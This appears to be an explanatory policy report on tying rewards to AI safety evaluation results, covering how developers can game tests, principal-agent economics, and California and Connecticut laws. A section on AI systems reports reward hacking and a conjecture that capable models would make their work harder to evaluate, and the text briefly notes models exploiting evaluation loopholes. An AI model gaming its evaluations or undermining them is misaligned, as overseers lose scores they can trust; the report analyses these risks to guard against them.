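# Rewarding AI safety evaluation results without rewarding gaming

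## What does it mean to reward a safety evaluation, and what counts as gaming it?

A safety evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a structured test of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, meant to show how dangerous or how well safeguarded the system is. AI companies test their own systems, and outside evaluators and government institutes also run tests. The results can inform a decision, such as whether to release a system, but they can also bring rewards. A government might give legal protection or a tax credit to a developer whose system does well, a buyer might favour that developer for a contract, and a company might pay its own staff for the result.

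Rewards for safety evaluation results are meant to encourage developers to make their systems safer. Nobody can reward safety directly, so whoever offers the reward has to tie it to a measured standard, meaning a score, threshold or checklist that stands for safety. Developers can sometimes game that standard, which means raising the measured result in ways that leave the system no safer, or make it less safe. How they do this depends first on the type of evaluation.

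### Three kinds of evaluation

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a system can do when testers push it hard, such as whether it can break into computers or copy itself onto new ones. A low score is the favorable result. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A failed attempt may mean that the model is harmless or that the tester did not try hard enough, which can involve giving the model tools, allowing many attempts and sometimes training it further on the task. If a model succeeds at a break-in once in fifty attempts on average, a single attempt has a 2% chance of revealing the capability, while fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. A developer who profits from a low score therefore has a reason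 to allow only one attempt.

Some of this pressure exists without any outside reward. Under the scaling policy Anthropic had in 2025, as Grey and Segerie describe it, more capable models required stricter evaluations and safety measures, so a low capability score saved the company work.

Tests of safeguards measure whether the protections around a system hold, for example whether a chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent, or whether a monitoring program catches an AI agent that tries to slip past it. A high score looks good, so developers are tempted to tune the system to behave well on the evaluator's items and no better elsewhere. Weak testing also raises the score, because a tester who makes little effort gets past few defences. Grey and Segerie divide the field differently, into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do by default) and control (whether safety measures survive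 a model that works against them). For designing a reward, propensity and control tests fit best with safeguard tests, because the developer wants to show good behaviour rather than inability.

An audit of a developer's practices checks whether the organisation has a procedure for halting a release, who can invoke it, and how the organisation guards its models against theft. In *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's account of audit in British universities, Strathern (1997) observed that auditors examined the institution's provision for educating students more than the education itself. An AI audit likewise examines provision for safety rather than safety itself. This encourages developers to produce paperwork, such as a well-drafted halting procedure that nobody in the company would dare to use.

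### What a reward can depend on, and who can receive it

A government, buyer or employer could tie a reward to any of the following:

- Spending on safety, such as researchers' salaries or computing time for tests. Spending is easy to count, but a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Grey and Segerie use the word "safetywashing" for a close relative, presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.
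- Testing. The developer earns the reward by carrying out and reporting an adequate test, whatever the test shows (a test-based reward).
- Disclosure of results, methods or incidents, where the risk is a long document that leaves out what matters.
- A score on the evaluation (a result-based reward).
- Later outcomes in the real world, such as a period without serious incidents. This is also a result-based reward, and it comes closest to safety. But outcomes arrive late, the worst ones are rare, and a company that earns money for a clean record has a reason not to report a dirty one.

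Rewards don't have to be financial. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) list reputation, managers' bonuses and renewed tenure, larger budgets for the best performers, and "earned autonomy", which means lighter oversight for organisations that do well. An AI regulator could offer earned autonomy immediately, at no cost to its budget.

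The reward may go to the company, an executive, the team that builds or tests the system, or the evaluator. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a review of school testing in the United States, begins with the question of who is holding whom accountable, because accountability works differently and has different side effects at each level. School districts compete on published averages, teachers' pay may depend on their pupils' progress, and pupils may need a certain score to move up a grade. The level matters in AI too. A tax credit to the company may never reach the engineer who sets up the test, whereas a bonus to that engineer tempts the person best placed to game it. An evaluator that wins repeat business from developers who like its findings is also being rewarded, whether or not anyone intended it.

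### One chatbot and 500 dangerous requests

A hypothetical example shows the difference between improving a chatbot's safety and gaming its evaluation. An evaluator sends a chatbot 500 dangerous requests and counts the refusals. A buyer will pay the developer a bonus if the chatbot refuses at least 450, or 90%. The chatbot currently refuses 440, or 88%, and would refuse the same share of the much wider range of dangerous requests that real users might send. The developer could earn the bonus in several ways.

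| What the developer does | Result the buyer sees | Refusal rate on fresh dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the chatbot on a wide range of dangerous requests and adds a better filter | 470 of 500 (94%) | 94% |
| Obtains the 500 requests and trains the chatbot to refuse those | 500 of 500 (100%) | 88% |
| Runs the test twenty times and reports the best run | Probably 450 or more | 88% |
| Picks an evaluator who counts half-refusals as refusals | 455 of 500 (91%) | 88% |
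| Strikes 20 failures from the record as "faulty items" | 440 of 480 (92%) | 88% |

Broad retraining is the only real improvement, although training on the test items produces the best score.

A seller can mislead a buyer without stating anything false by reporting only the best of many runs. Chatbots generate replies partly at random, so the number of refusals varies between runs. If each reply has an independent 88% chance of being a refusal, a single run reaches 450 refusals about 9% of the time, but at least one run in twenty does so about 86% of the time. Searching many runs for the most extreme result is good practice in a test of dangerous capabilities, where the tester is looking for the worst the model can do. In a test of safeguards, an honest report includes all twenty runs.

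Lenient grading can look like a difference of opinion. A chatbot may decline to explain how to make a poison and then list the ingredients. If 15 of the 60 original failures are replies of this kind, an evaluator who counts them as refusals raises the score from 440 to 455, and a developer who knows in advance how each evaluator would grade them can choose the one who will give the higher score. Removing test items can also be a matter of judgment, since some items really are faulty, but a developer who removes sound ones falsifies the record as much as if it had made up the replies.

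A buyer who sees only that the chatbot passed cannot tell these cases apart. Bevan and Hood describe the same problem in hospitals, where a met target may mean that all is well, that unmeasured work has suffered, that staff have met the target but missed its purpose, or that someone has manipulated the data. Their example of missing the purpose involves family doctors, who had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In 2005, a voter complained to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that in many places patients could no longer book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

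Developers can game an evaluation without acting in bad faith. Evaluators have already caught AI models exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and NIST, the US standards institute, judges whether this is cheating by the evaluator's intent. A solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement counts as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule. The same approach works for developers. A team that builds thirty versions of its chatbot and keeps the one that scores highest on the 500 requests has tuned to the test to some degree, though it never trained on any of them and may believe it was only choosing the safest version.

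A chatbot that refuses everything scores 500, and it would refuse new dangerous requests just as reliably, so the gain in safety is real. But it is useless to a nurse with a question about overdoses. Bevan and Hood would call this gaming, because their definition includes any loss of performance where no target applies. Under a definition limited to safety, the lost usefulness is an unwanted side effect of the reward, not gaming, and the buyer would need a separate measure of usefulness to detect it.

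### Preparation that also improves safety

The hard cases lie between broad retraining and training on the test items. Suppose the developer never sees the 500 requests but learns that they cover weapons and computer crime and leave out fraud and stalking. It trains the chatbot on thousands of new requests about weapons and computer crime, and the chatbot does become safer in those fields. Suppose also that those fields account for half of all dangerous requests in real use, and that refusals rise from 88% to 96% in that half and stay at 88% in the other. The test score then rises eight points, but the refusal rate for all dangerous requests in real use rises only four. If the developer took people off fraud and stalking to do this work, and refusals there dropped to 80%, the test score would still rise eight points, but the overall refusal rate would not change.

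Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, uses the term "reallocation" for teachers under pressure to raise scores moving time from untested material to tested material. He gives every element of a subject two weights, one for how strongly it affects the test score and one for how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Reallocation inflates scores when teachers neglect elements that matter a lot to the conclusion but count for little on the test. But if a safety test concentrates on the gravest hazards, the buyer may want the developer to shift effort toward them.

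Koretz distinguishes reallocation from coaching, which exploits incidental features of the test. One preparation book for the Massachusetts exams encouraged pupils to memorise the most common right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, such as 3:4:5, so that they could answer questions on Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it. A chatbot would do much the same if most of the evaluator's items happened to ask for "step-by-step instructions" and it learned to refuse requests containing that phrase. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, a working paper on school tests, explains that coaching is hard to prevent through test design because the features that make a test reliable also give teachers something to coach. For example, a fixed set of 500 requests makes scores comparable between companies and years, but it also gives developers a stable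 target.

People who profit from a score will argue about what counts as gaming it. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that they had achieved the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Most observers found teaching the answers scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people still debated whether contractors could properly drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

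A second measurement would settle more of these arguments than a rule about methods. Koretz describes studies that compare gains on the rewarded test with gains on a lower-stakes test. There are few such studies, but he concludes from them that score inflation is common and often very large. The two tests may also differ in content, so a small gap between the gains proves little. For the chatbot, the second test would be a new batch of requests from every field the buyer cares about, including fraud and stalking.

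### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People discussing this problem often cite two maxims from the 1970s, which make different claims. The first comes from *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975). In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, and each targeted the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the targeted measures had broken down the most. Goodhart's law is that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

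*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes Goodhart's original line as a humorous aside based on limited observation. It adds that authorities that set a target want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. A government that had staked its reputation on rewarding safe AI would be in the same position. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's, and it is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that people have used the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

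Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence does not include the claim about distorting the process. Campbell gave the example of some American police forces that were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. One response was to leave complaints unrecorded, which made the statistic inaccurate. Another was to give a burglar a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed, so the pressure also corrupted the justice process itself. For the chatbot, Goodhart's law predicts that 450 refusals will become a less reliable measure of safety. Campbell's law predicts that the developer's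 safety work will itself get worse, as it does when staff stop working on fraud and stalking.

Campbell may have been the first of the two to make the point, since he presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, according to the 1976 printing of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised school tests whom Koretz quotes, was earlier than both. He warned in 1951 that widespread use of a test would weaken the correlation between its scores and the abilities they were supposed to indicate.

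"Law" is too strong a word for either maxim. Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal, and he named indicators that seemed to hold up fairly well, including the US cost-of-living index, even though it influenced political decisions. He wanted researchers to find out what protected these indicators. He noted that an outside evaluator caught the contractors in Texarkana.

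## Why does paying for an imperfect measure distort effort?

The contractors in Texarkana did what their contract paid them to do. Economists study such arrangements with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it cannot fully observe. Most early models gave the agent a single task, so the principal only had to decide how strongly to reward work on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the agent several tasks, so pay affects how the agent divides its attention as well as how hard it works.

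Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to shift effort away from untested skills such as creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if teachers respond strongly to bonuses. In their model, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the agent's time become harder to measure.

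Baker found in 1992 that the best reward is weaker when a measure matches the principal's goal less closely, according to a summary in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026). His later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002), distinguishes a measure's distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal wants, from its risk, which is the influence of chance. Sending a chatbot 5,000 dangerous requests instead of 500 reduces the risk because lucky and unlucky replies even out, but it doesn't reduce distortion if the developer can train on the 5,000 just as easily.

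### A developer that can tune to the test

Suppose a developer can raise its score on a safety evaluation by doing real safety work, in an amount a, or by tuning its system to the test, in an amount g. The two together cost the developer (a² + g²)/2, so each extra unit of either costs more than the one before. The score is a + kg, where k is the number of points a unit of tuning adds. The public gains a from the safety work and nothing from the tuning. A government pays the developer b per point.

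The developer's profit is b(a + kg) − (a² + g²)/2. The developer increases each activity until another unit would cost more than it earns. Another unit of safety work earns b and costs a, so the developer stops at a = b. Another unit of tuning earns kb and costs g, so the developer stops at g = kb. A higher reward therefore increases safety work and tuning in the same proportion.

The reward only moves money from the government to the developer, so the net gain to society is the public's gain minus the developer's costs, or b − b²(1 + k²)/2. This is largest when b = 1/(1 + k²).

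| Points per unit of tuning (k) | Best reward per point (b) | Safety work (a) | Tuning (g) | Score | Net gain | Net gain if b stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

The easier a test is to game, the weaker the reward on it should be. A government that paid the full rate on the most gameable test would do worse than one that paid nothing, because the developer would waste so much on tuning. In general, any rate above twice the best one does harm. When the government pays the best rate, the score is the same in all three rows even though real safety work falls from 1 to 0.2, so the government could not tell from the score alone which row it was in.

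If the government counts its own payments as a loss, the best rate is half as high in every row, but it falls with k in the same way. Anything that makes tuning less effective or more expensive, including audits and penalties, allows a higher rate.

Budde (2006) derives a general version of this result in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. On a graph with safety work on the horizontal axis and tuning on the vertical axis, an arrow for what the public values runs along the horizontal axis, and an arrow for what the score rewards goes one step along and k steps up. Baker had proposed the cosine of the angle between the arrows as an index of how well a measure fits its purpose. Budde shows that the square of this cosine is the share of the best possible net gain that a reward can achieve. The share is a half when k = 1 (an angle of 45 degrees) and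 a fifth when k = 2 (about 63 degrees).

Budde's formula also covers risk. If chance affects the score and the developer dislikes uncertain income, the best reward is 1/(1 + k² + rσ²), where σ² is the variance of the score and r is how strongly the developer dislikes the uncertainty. With k = 1, raising rσ² from 0 to 1 lowers the best reward from a half to a third. A large company may barely mind this uncertainty, but an employee whose salary depends on the score probably will mind it.

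The example assumes that tuning makes safety work neither easier nor harder, which may be wrong. A developer might use the same software to generate practice requests for both, so that doing more of one makes the other easier. Budde works through such a case, with a measure that counts both activities equally (k = 1). The best reward then achieves three quarters of the possible gain instead of half, because some of the tuning that seemed wasted helps the safety work.

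### Safety work that no test measures

Some safety work does not affect any test score, such as an engineer spending a week investigating a strange result that nobody asked about. Suppose staff already do some of this work without being rewarded for it, and each unit is worth v to the public. If each extra unit of measured safety work displaces c units of this unmeasured work, its net value to the public is only 1 − vc, and the best reward becomes b = (1 − vc)/(1 + k²).

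The best bonus is zero when the measured work is worth exactly as much as the unmeasured work it replaces (vc = 1). For example, if the two compete hour for hour (c = 1) and are equally valuable (v = 1), the government should pay nothing for the score, even if nobody can game the test (k = 0). If the unmeasured work is half as valuable and k = 1, the best bonus is 0.25, half of what it would be if the two didn't compete. If tuning also uses those hours, the formula's numerator becomes 1 − vc(1 + k). With k = 1 and c = 1, the best bonus is then zero when the unmeasured work is only half as valuable as the measured work.

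Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same condition in a more general form. When the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, their formula gives a negative bonus, meaning the principal would pay for low scores. They point out that this fails if the agent can lower its score without effort, so the principal's best option is a zero bonus. If the two kinds of work help each other, the bonus should be higher than the test alone would justify. For example, better records of how a chatbot responds might improve its score and help engineers notice problems outside the test.

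This distortion occurs only if people would do some unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise the bonus has nothing to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a certain number of hours and need extra pay only to go beyond that. In their example of a contractor renovating a house, the owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. For a fixed price, the contractor will happily work a certain number of hours and divide them as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on detail. The contractor then abandons detail entirely, so the best contract has no bonus.

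Few real contractors are so indifferent between tasks, and a small bonus would probably shift only some of their hours. But Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, since the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and check its quality.

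They also cite studies of electronics companies that employed salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of direct employment, which usually comes with weaker incentives, was the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales. This evidence suggests that companies choose contracts much as the model predicts, but it doesn't show that those contracts produce better work.

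A principal can also protect unmeasured work without changing the bonus, by limiting the time an agent spends on competing activities or by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Splitting the tasks matters most for schemes that pay individual staff.

### Pass marks and sliding rewards

A government could pay for each point, as in the example above, or pay a fixed sum to every developer that reaches a pass mark. In the simplest case, a pass mark works just as well. If the government sets it at a score of 1 and offers a large enough prize, the developer will reach it as cheaply as it can, with a = 1/(1 + k²) and g = k/(1 + k²). These are the same amounts as in the table, and the government does not need to know k to get them. A pass mark also gives the developer no reason to keep tuning once it has passed.

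This depends on the government knowing the developer's costs well enough to set the mark correctly, and on chance not affecting the score. In practice, developers start from different levels of safety and scores vary from run to run. In the earlier example, a chatbot's developer earns a bonus if the chatbot refuses at least 450 of 500 dangerous requests. Suppose the bonus is $1 million. The next table shows how much a two-point improvement in the chatbot's true refusal rate adds to the developer's expected bonus from a single honest test, compared with a sliding reward of $50,000 per percentage point.

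| Improvement in true refusal rate | Added value with a pass mark at 90% | Added value with a sliding reward |
|---|---|---|
| 84% to 86% | About $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 86% to 88% | About $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 88% to 90% | About $440,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% to 92% | About $420,000 | $100,000 |
| 92% to 94% | About $45,000 | $100,000 |
| 94% to 96% | Under $1,000 | $100,000 |

The improvement in each row prevents the same number of dangerous answers, but a pass mark pays well only for improvements near the line, so a developer at 84% or 94% has little reason to make a small one. If chance didn't affect the score, the whole bonus would depend on the last step up to 450, and a developer just below the line would have the strongest reason both to improve and to game the test.

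A pass mark can also reward gambling. Suppose the developer of a chatbot at 88% can switch to a training method that is equally likely to produce a refusal rate of 84% or 92%. The average is still 88%, but the chance of earning the bonus rises from about 9% to about 48%. With a sliding reward, the switch would not raise the expected payment. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, analyse agents who can freely add this kind of risk. They show that a reward that rises at a constant rate with output is best for the principal if the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal cannot charge the agent for bad results.

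Holmstrom and Milgrom give another argument for a sliding reward, based on their earlier model of an agent that works over a period and can see its results adding up. The best contract in that model pays the same rate for every point, which gives the agent the same reason to work throughout. With a yearly pass mark, a developer that had secured its bonus by June could relax until January.

A fixed bonus for passing a threshold is sometimes better than a sliding reward. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, study fund managers who choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. They find that, under general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed bonus for a return above a threshold. A pass mark for AI safety would also make sense if the danger fell sharply at a particular level, for example if a safeguard was of little use until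 it stopped nearly every attack. Where each improvement prevents some harm, as with the chatbot, a sliding reward fits better, provided the government sets the rate low enough to allow for the fact that the test can be gamed.

### When the agent is an AI system

Developers also reward a measure when they train AI systems. They often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a model's answers in place of human judgment, and adjust the first model to raise its scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model learns to score well without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this problem, with the AI system rather than a company as the agent and the system's designer as the principal.

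One model of this distortion rests on four assumptions: the quality of an answer has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and the system has limited resources. The system then behaves as if it gave each measured dimension a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's importance to the designer, r is the reward the evaluation gives for it, and λ (between 0 and 1) is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the system.

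Wang and Huang prove that, when every dimension deserves at least some effort, the system puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the designer wants, which leaves the designer worse off. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions (w = 1), the evaluation covers one of them with r = 2, and λ = 0.5. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system spends 90% of its effort on the measured dimension, while the designer wants 50%.

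Wang and Huang acknowledge that Holmstrom and Milgrom had already established the basic result. In practice, a developer can often inspect a reward model and calculate in advance which dimensions the system will neglect, but a government can't inspect a company's motives this way.

Wang and Huang's second result concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. They assume that each tool adds at least one thing to check, as does each pair in some constant share of the pairs of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator with a budget of five checks per tool could cover up to 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. They prove that coverage falls toward zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

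They also claim that distortion grows without limit as coverage falls, but their proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls, which their first result does not establish. Their own formula contradicts this when the evaluation covers nothing, because every dimension would then have the same reduced weight and the system would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted. With the numbers above, a single measured dimension among 1,000 would receive less than 1% of the effort, and the designer would lose almost nothing from the distortion.

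Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, a system would start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They call behaviour below this threshold the Goodhart regime and behaviour above it, where the system corrupts the evaluation itself, the Campbell regime. They further conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable system could leave its designer worse off. They offer a partial argument for the threshold but do not verify a step that a full proof would need.

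For companies, the first result adds little to what economists knew in 1991. The result about tools matters mainly because it suggests that the tests behind any reward will cover less of what AI systems do. A company would not need to reach a threshold of capability before it could weaken an evaluation, because it can already lobby for an easier test. Wang and Huang's model also covers only a single period and leaves out companies' reputations and long-term customers.

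### Repeated dealings, reputation and motivation

A buyer that deals with the same developer for years can reward care that no score measures, for instance by renewing a contract because its own experts trust the developer's work. *Incentives in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1998) surveys models in which a principal makes such subjective assessments over repeated dealings. The arrangement works only if the developer trusts the buyer to judge fairly and the buyer can credibly threaten to leave. A government that relies on two or three AI developers would struggle to carry out that threat.

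Reputation can also make a strong reward safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees, who use someone else's equipment, with independent contractors, who own theirs. A large bonus for output tempts an employee to neglect the equipment, while a contractor bears the loss if it wears out. They point to fast-food chains, where franchise holders paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, but managers of company-owned restaurants usually received no bonus for sales or profit. A developer's reputation is a similar asset. If a serious accident would ruin the company, its executives have a reason to protect unmeasured safety work even when test scores earn money. But this only works for harms that people would discover and trace to the developer, and the company's losses may be much smaller than the public's.

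Some people will do unmeasured work because they care about it. Chaigneau and colleagues model a manager who divides a company's resources between profits, which are easy to measure, and social impact, which is hard to measure. Paying only for profits leads the manager to neglect impact, while paying for an impact rating encourages the manager to improve the rating rather than the impact. The board can do better by appointing a manager who cares more about impact than the board does and tying pay strongly to profits. By the same reasoning, a developer whose leaders insist on unmeasured safety work could safely receive a stronger reward for its evaluation score. In the formula above, such leaders reduce c, the amount of unmeasured work that measured work displaces.

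But the government would have to identify those leaders, and Chaigneau and colleagues show that managers may exaggerate their preferences when they can signal them through gestures such as charitable donations. They also describe a 2016 model by Bénabou and Tirole in which employers cannot observe motivation, and the people who care most about the unmeasured task tend to choose jobs with weaker bonuses. A strong reward might therefore attract people who care less about that task.

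A reward may also weaken existing motivation, which economists call crowding out. An engineer who once tested a system thoroughly out of professional pride might come to treat testing as a paid service and do only as much as the bonus pays for. Suppose the developer in the worked example cares enough about safety to do half a unit of real safety work with no reward, and that k = 1. Without a reward, the net gain to society is 0.375. If the motivation survives, the best reward is 0.25 per point, which raises the net gain to about 0.44. If the reward destroys the motivation, the net gain is at most 0.25, which is less than with no reward. Society is worse off with the reward if it destroys more than about two fifths of the original motivation, even if the government then sets the best rate for what remains.

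A reward could crowd out some motivation in an AI company, but how much is uncertain. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives at work, reports that output responds strongly to performance pay, which suggests that crowding out seldom cancels a bonus's effect on the work it rewards. But unmeasured work, such as the engineer's week on a strange result, could still decline while measured output rises.

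## What rewards for AI safety results exist or have been proposed?

Most rewards for AI safety results are still proposals. California has enacted one, which gives developers who undergo an audit a small advantage in court. Its legislature had considered a much stronger version.

### Legal protection in California

Under the March 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), private bodies would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence against any resulting claim except one of intentional misconduct. Proving an affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers but could not have changed their plans for assessing developers, according to the California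 Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The committee objected that immunity from lawsuits discourages people from taking care. The objection is especially strong for safety work that no test measures. A developer who may have to pay for any injury its product causes has a reason to prevent injuries that a certifier never thought to check for, and a certificate that blocks lawsuits removes much of that reason. Developers would also have looked for the most lenient certifier, and they might have had few to choose from. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify, including itself.

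A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. A court accepts such a presumption until the other side produces enough evidence against it, which a plaintiff might have done by showing that the developer ignored warnings after certification. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption may have offered less protection than its name suggests.

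The legislature then dropped the presumption too. By July 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going well beyond it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). State-approved auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have applied the higher standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left on 9 September 2026.

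The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covers lawsuits over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system. In these lawsuits, "the fact that an audit has been performed" in line with a standard identified under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit can therefore count as evidence, but it does not settle the case. A court would probably have considered a serious audit relevant anyway, so the clause may change little. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

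A hypothetical lawsuit shows how far the reward shrank. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100 million from a developer with no certificate or audit and has a 40% chance of winning. The developer's expected loss is $40 million. The chances in the last two rows are guesses.

| Version of SB 813 | What the developer needs | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | A certificate | 0% | $40 million |
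| Rebuttable presumption | A certificate | 30% | $10 million |
| Relevant evidence (enacted) | An audit | 36% | $4 million |

Read literally, the enacted reward is test-based and does not depend on passing the audit, because the clause mentions neither a result nor a certificate. But a judge or jury will want to know what the auditor found. The Mondaq commentary explains that a companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to include the results and the remedies for any deficiencies. A plaintiff could use a bad report against the developer. An audit that found a fault might help a developer who fixed it promptly and hurt one who ignored it. The court would therefore decide the audit's effect on the developer's case, and only after someone had been harmed.

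A bad report can hurt the developer that commissioned it, so developers have a reason to hire an unofficial reviewer first and commission the official audit only once they expect a good result. This could be useful if the developer fixes the problems the reviewer finds, but the developer might fix only the paperwork. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without trying to make the model misbehave. The clause on lawsuits also does not require an IVO to have carried out the audit.

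Developers may also argue about which standards count. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill partly because it did not establish who identifies a standard or how. A developer in court would favour the easiest standard its audit had met. BSA also predicted that companies would feel pressure to buy audits defensively, although the law makes them voluntary. A supporter of the law would welcome that pressure if the audits are good.

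Developers will have to wait for most of this. The law gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, but an executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027.

The same order called for recommendations on stronger rules by 16 November. The agency's report is dated that day, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. The report proposes moving away from voluntary audits. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

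These recommendations have no force until the legislature acts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. If audits became compulsory, having had one would no longer distinguish a careful developer. Courts would probably pay more attention to the findings, and SB 813's reward for being tested would become more of a reward for good results.

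### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut also dropped a proposed legal reward. An earlier version of its 2026 online safety bill included a safe harbour programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). AI users who followed the programme's guidelines would have gained certain protections under the state's data privacy and unfair trade laws, and a chance to correct violations.

An amendment to a Connecticut bill removed its safe harbour and added a pilot of independent verification, according to the state Office of Legislative Research's analysis, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five outside bodies to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. The bill became law in May 2026, and the pilot starts on 1 July 2027,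 according to the blog of BABL AI, a vendor. Fathom describes the pilot as voluntary but places it in a different bill.

Without the safe harbour, a company may benefit from good findings mainly by showing them to customers. This is worth less than protection from lawsuits, so the company also has less reason to game the verification. The approved bodies have more at stake, since a successful pilot could lead to a permanent programme and more business for them. They might therefore prefer clients who are likely to do well.

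### Milestone prizes

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union use prizes to reward technical advances directly. The EU would announce a series of safety milestones, each with a fixed payment for the first developer whose model reached it. The other developers could then compete for the next milestone. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, the tests and the size of the payments, which would increase as the milestones became more demanding.

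Rehse and colleagues hope prizes would help developers find methods that improve safety predictably. Developers of large models already know roughly how much performance improves with more data and computing power, which helped them raise billions of dollars. The EU would pay for a milestone only if someone reached it, whereas grants pay for effort whether or not it succeeds.

The brief's main example of a safety measure is factual accuracy when a user asks for it. This is an odd choice for a public prize, because customers already pay for accurate answers, so developers would work on accuracy anyway. The brief also lists help with biological weapons among the risks. Preventing that fits the argument better, since most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

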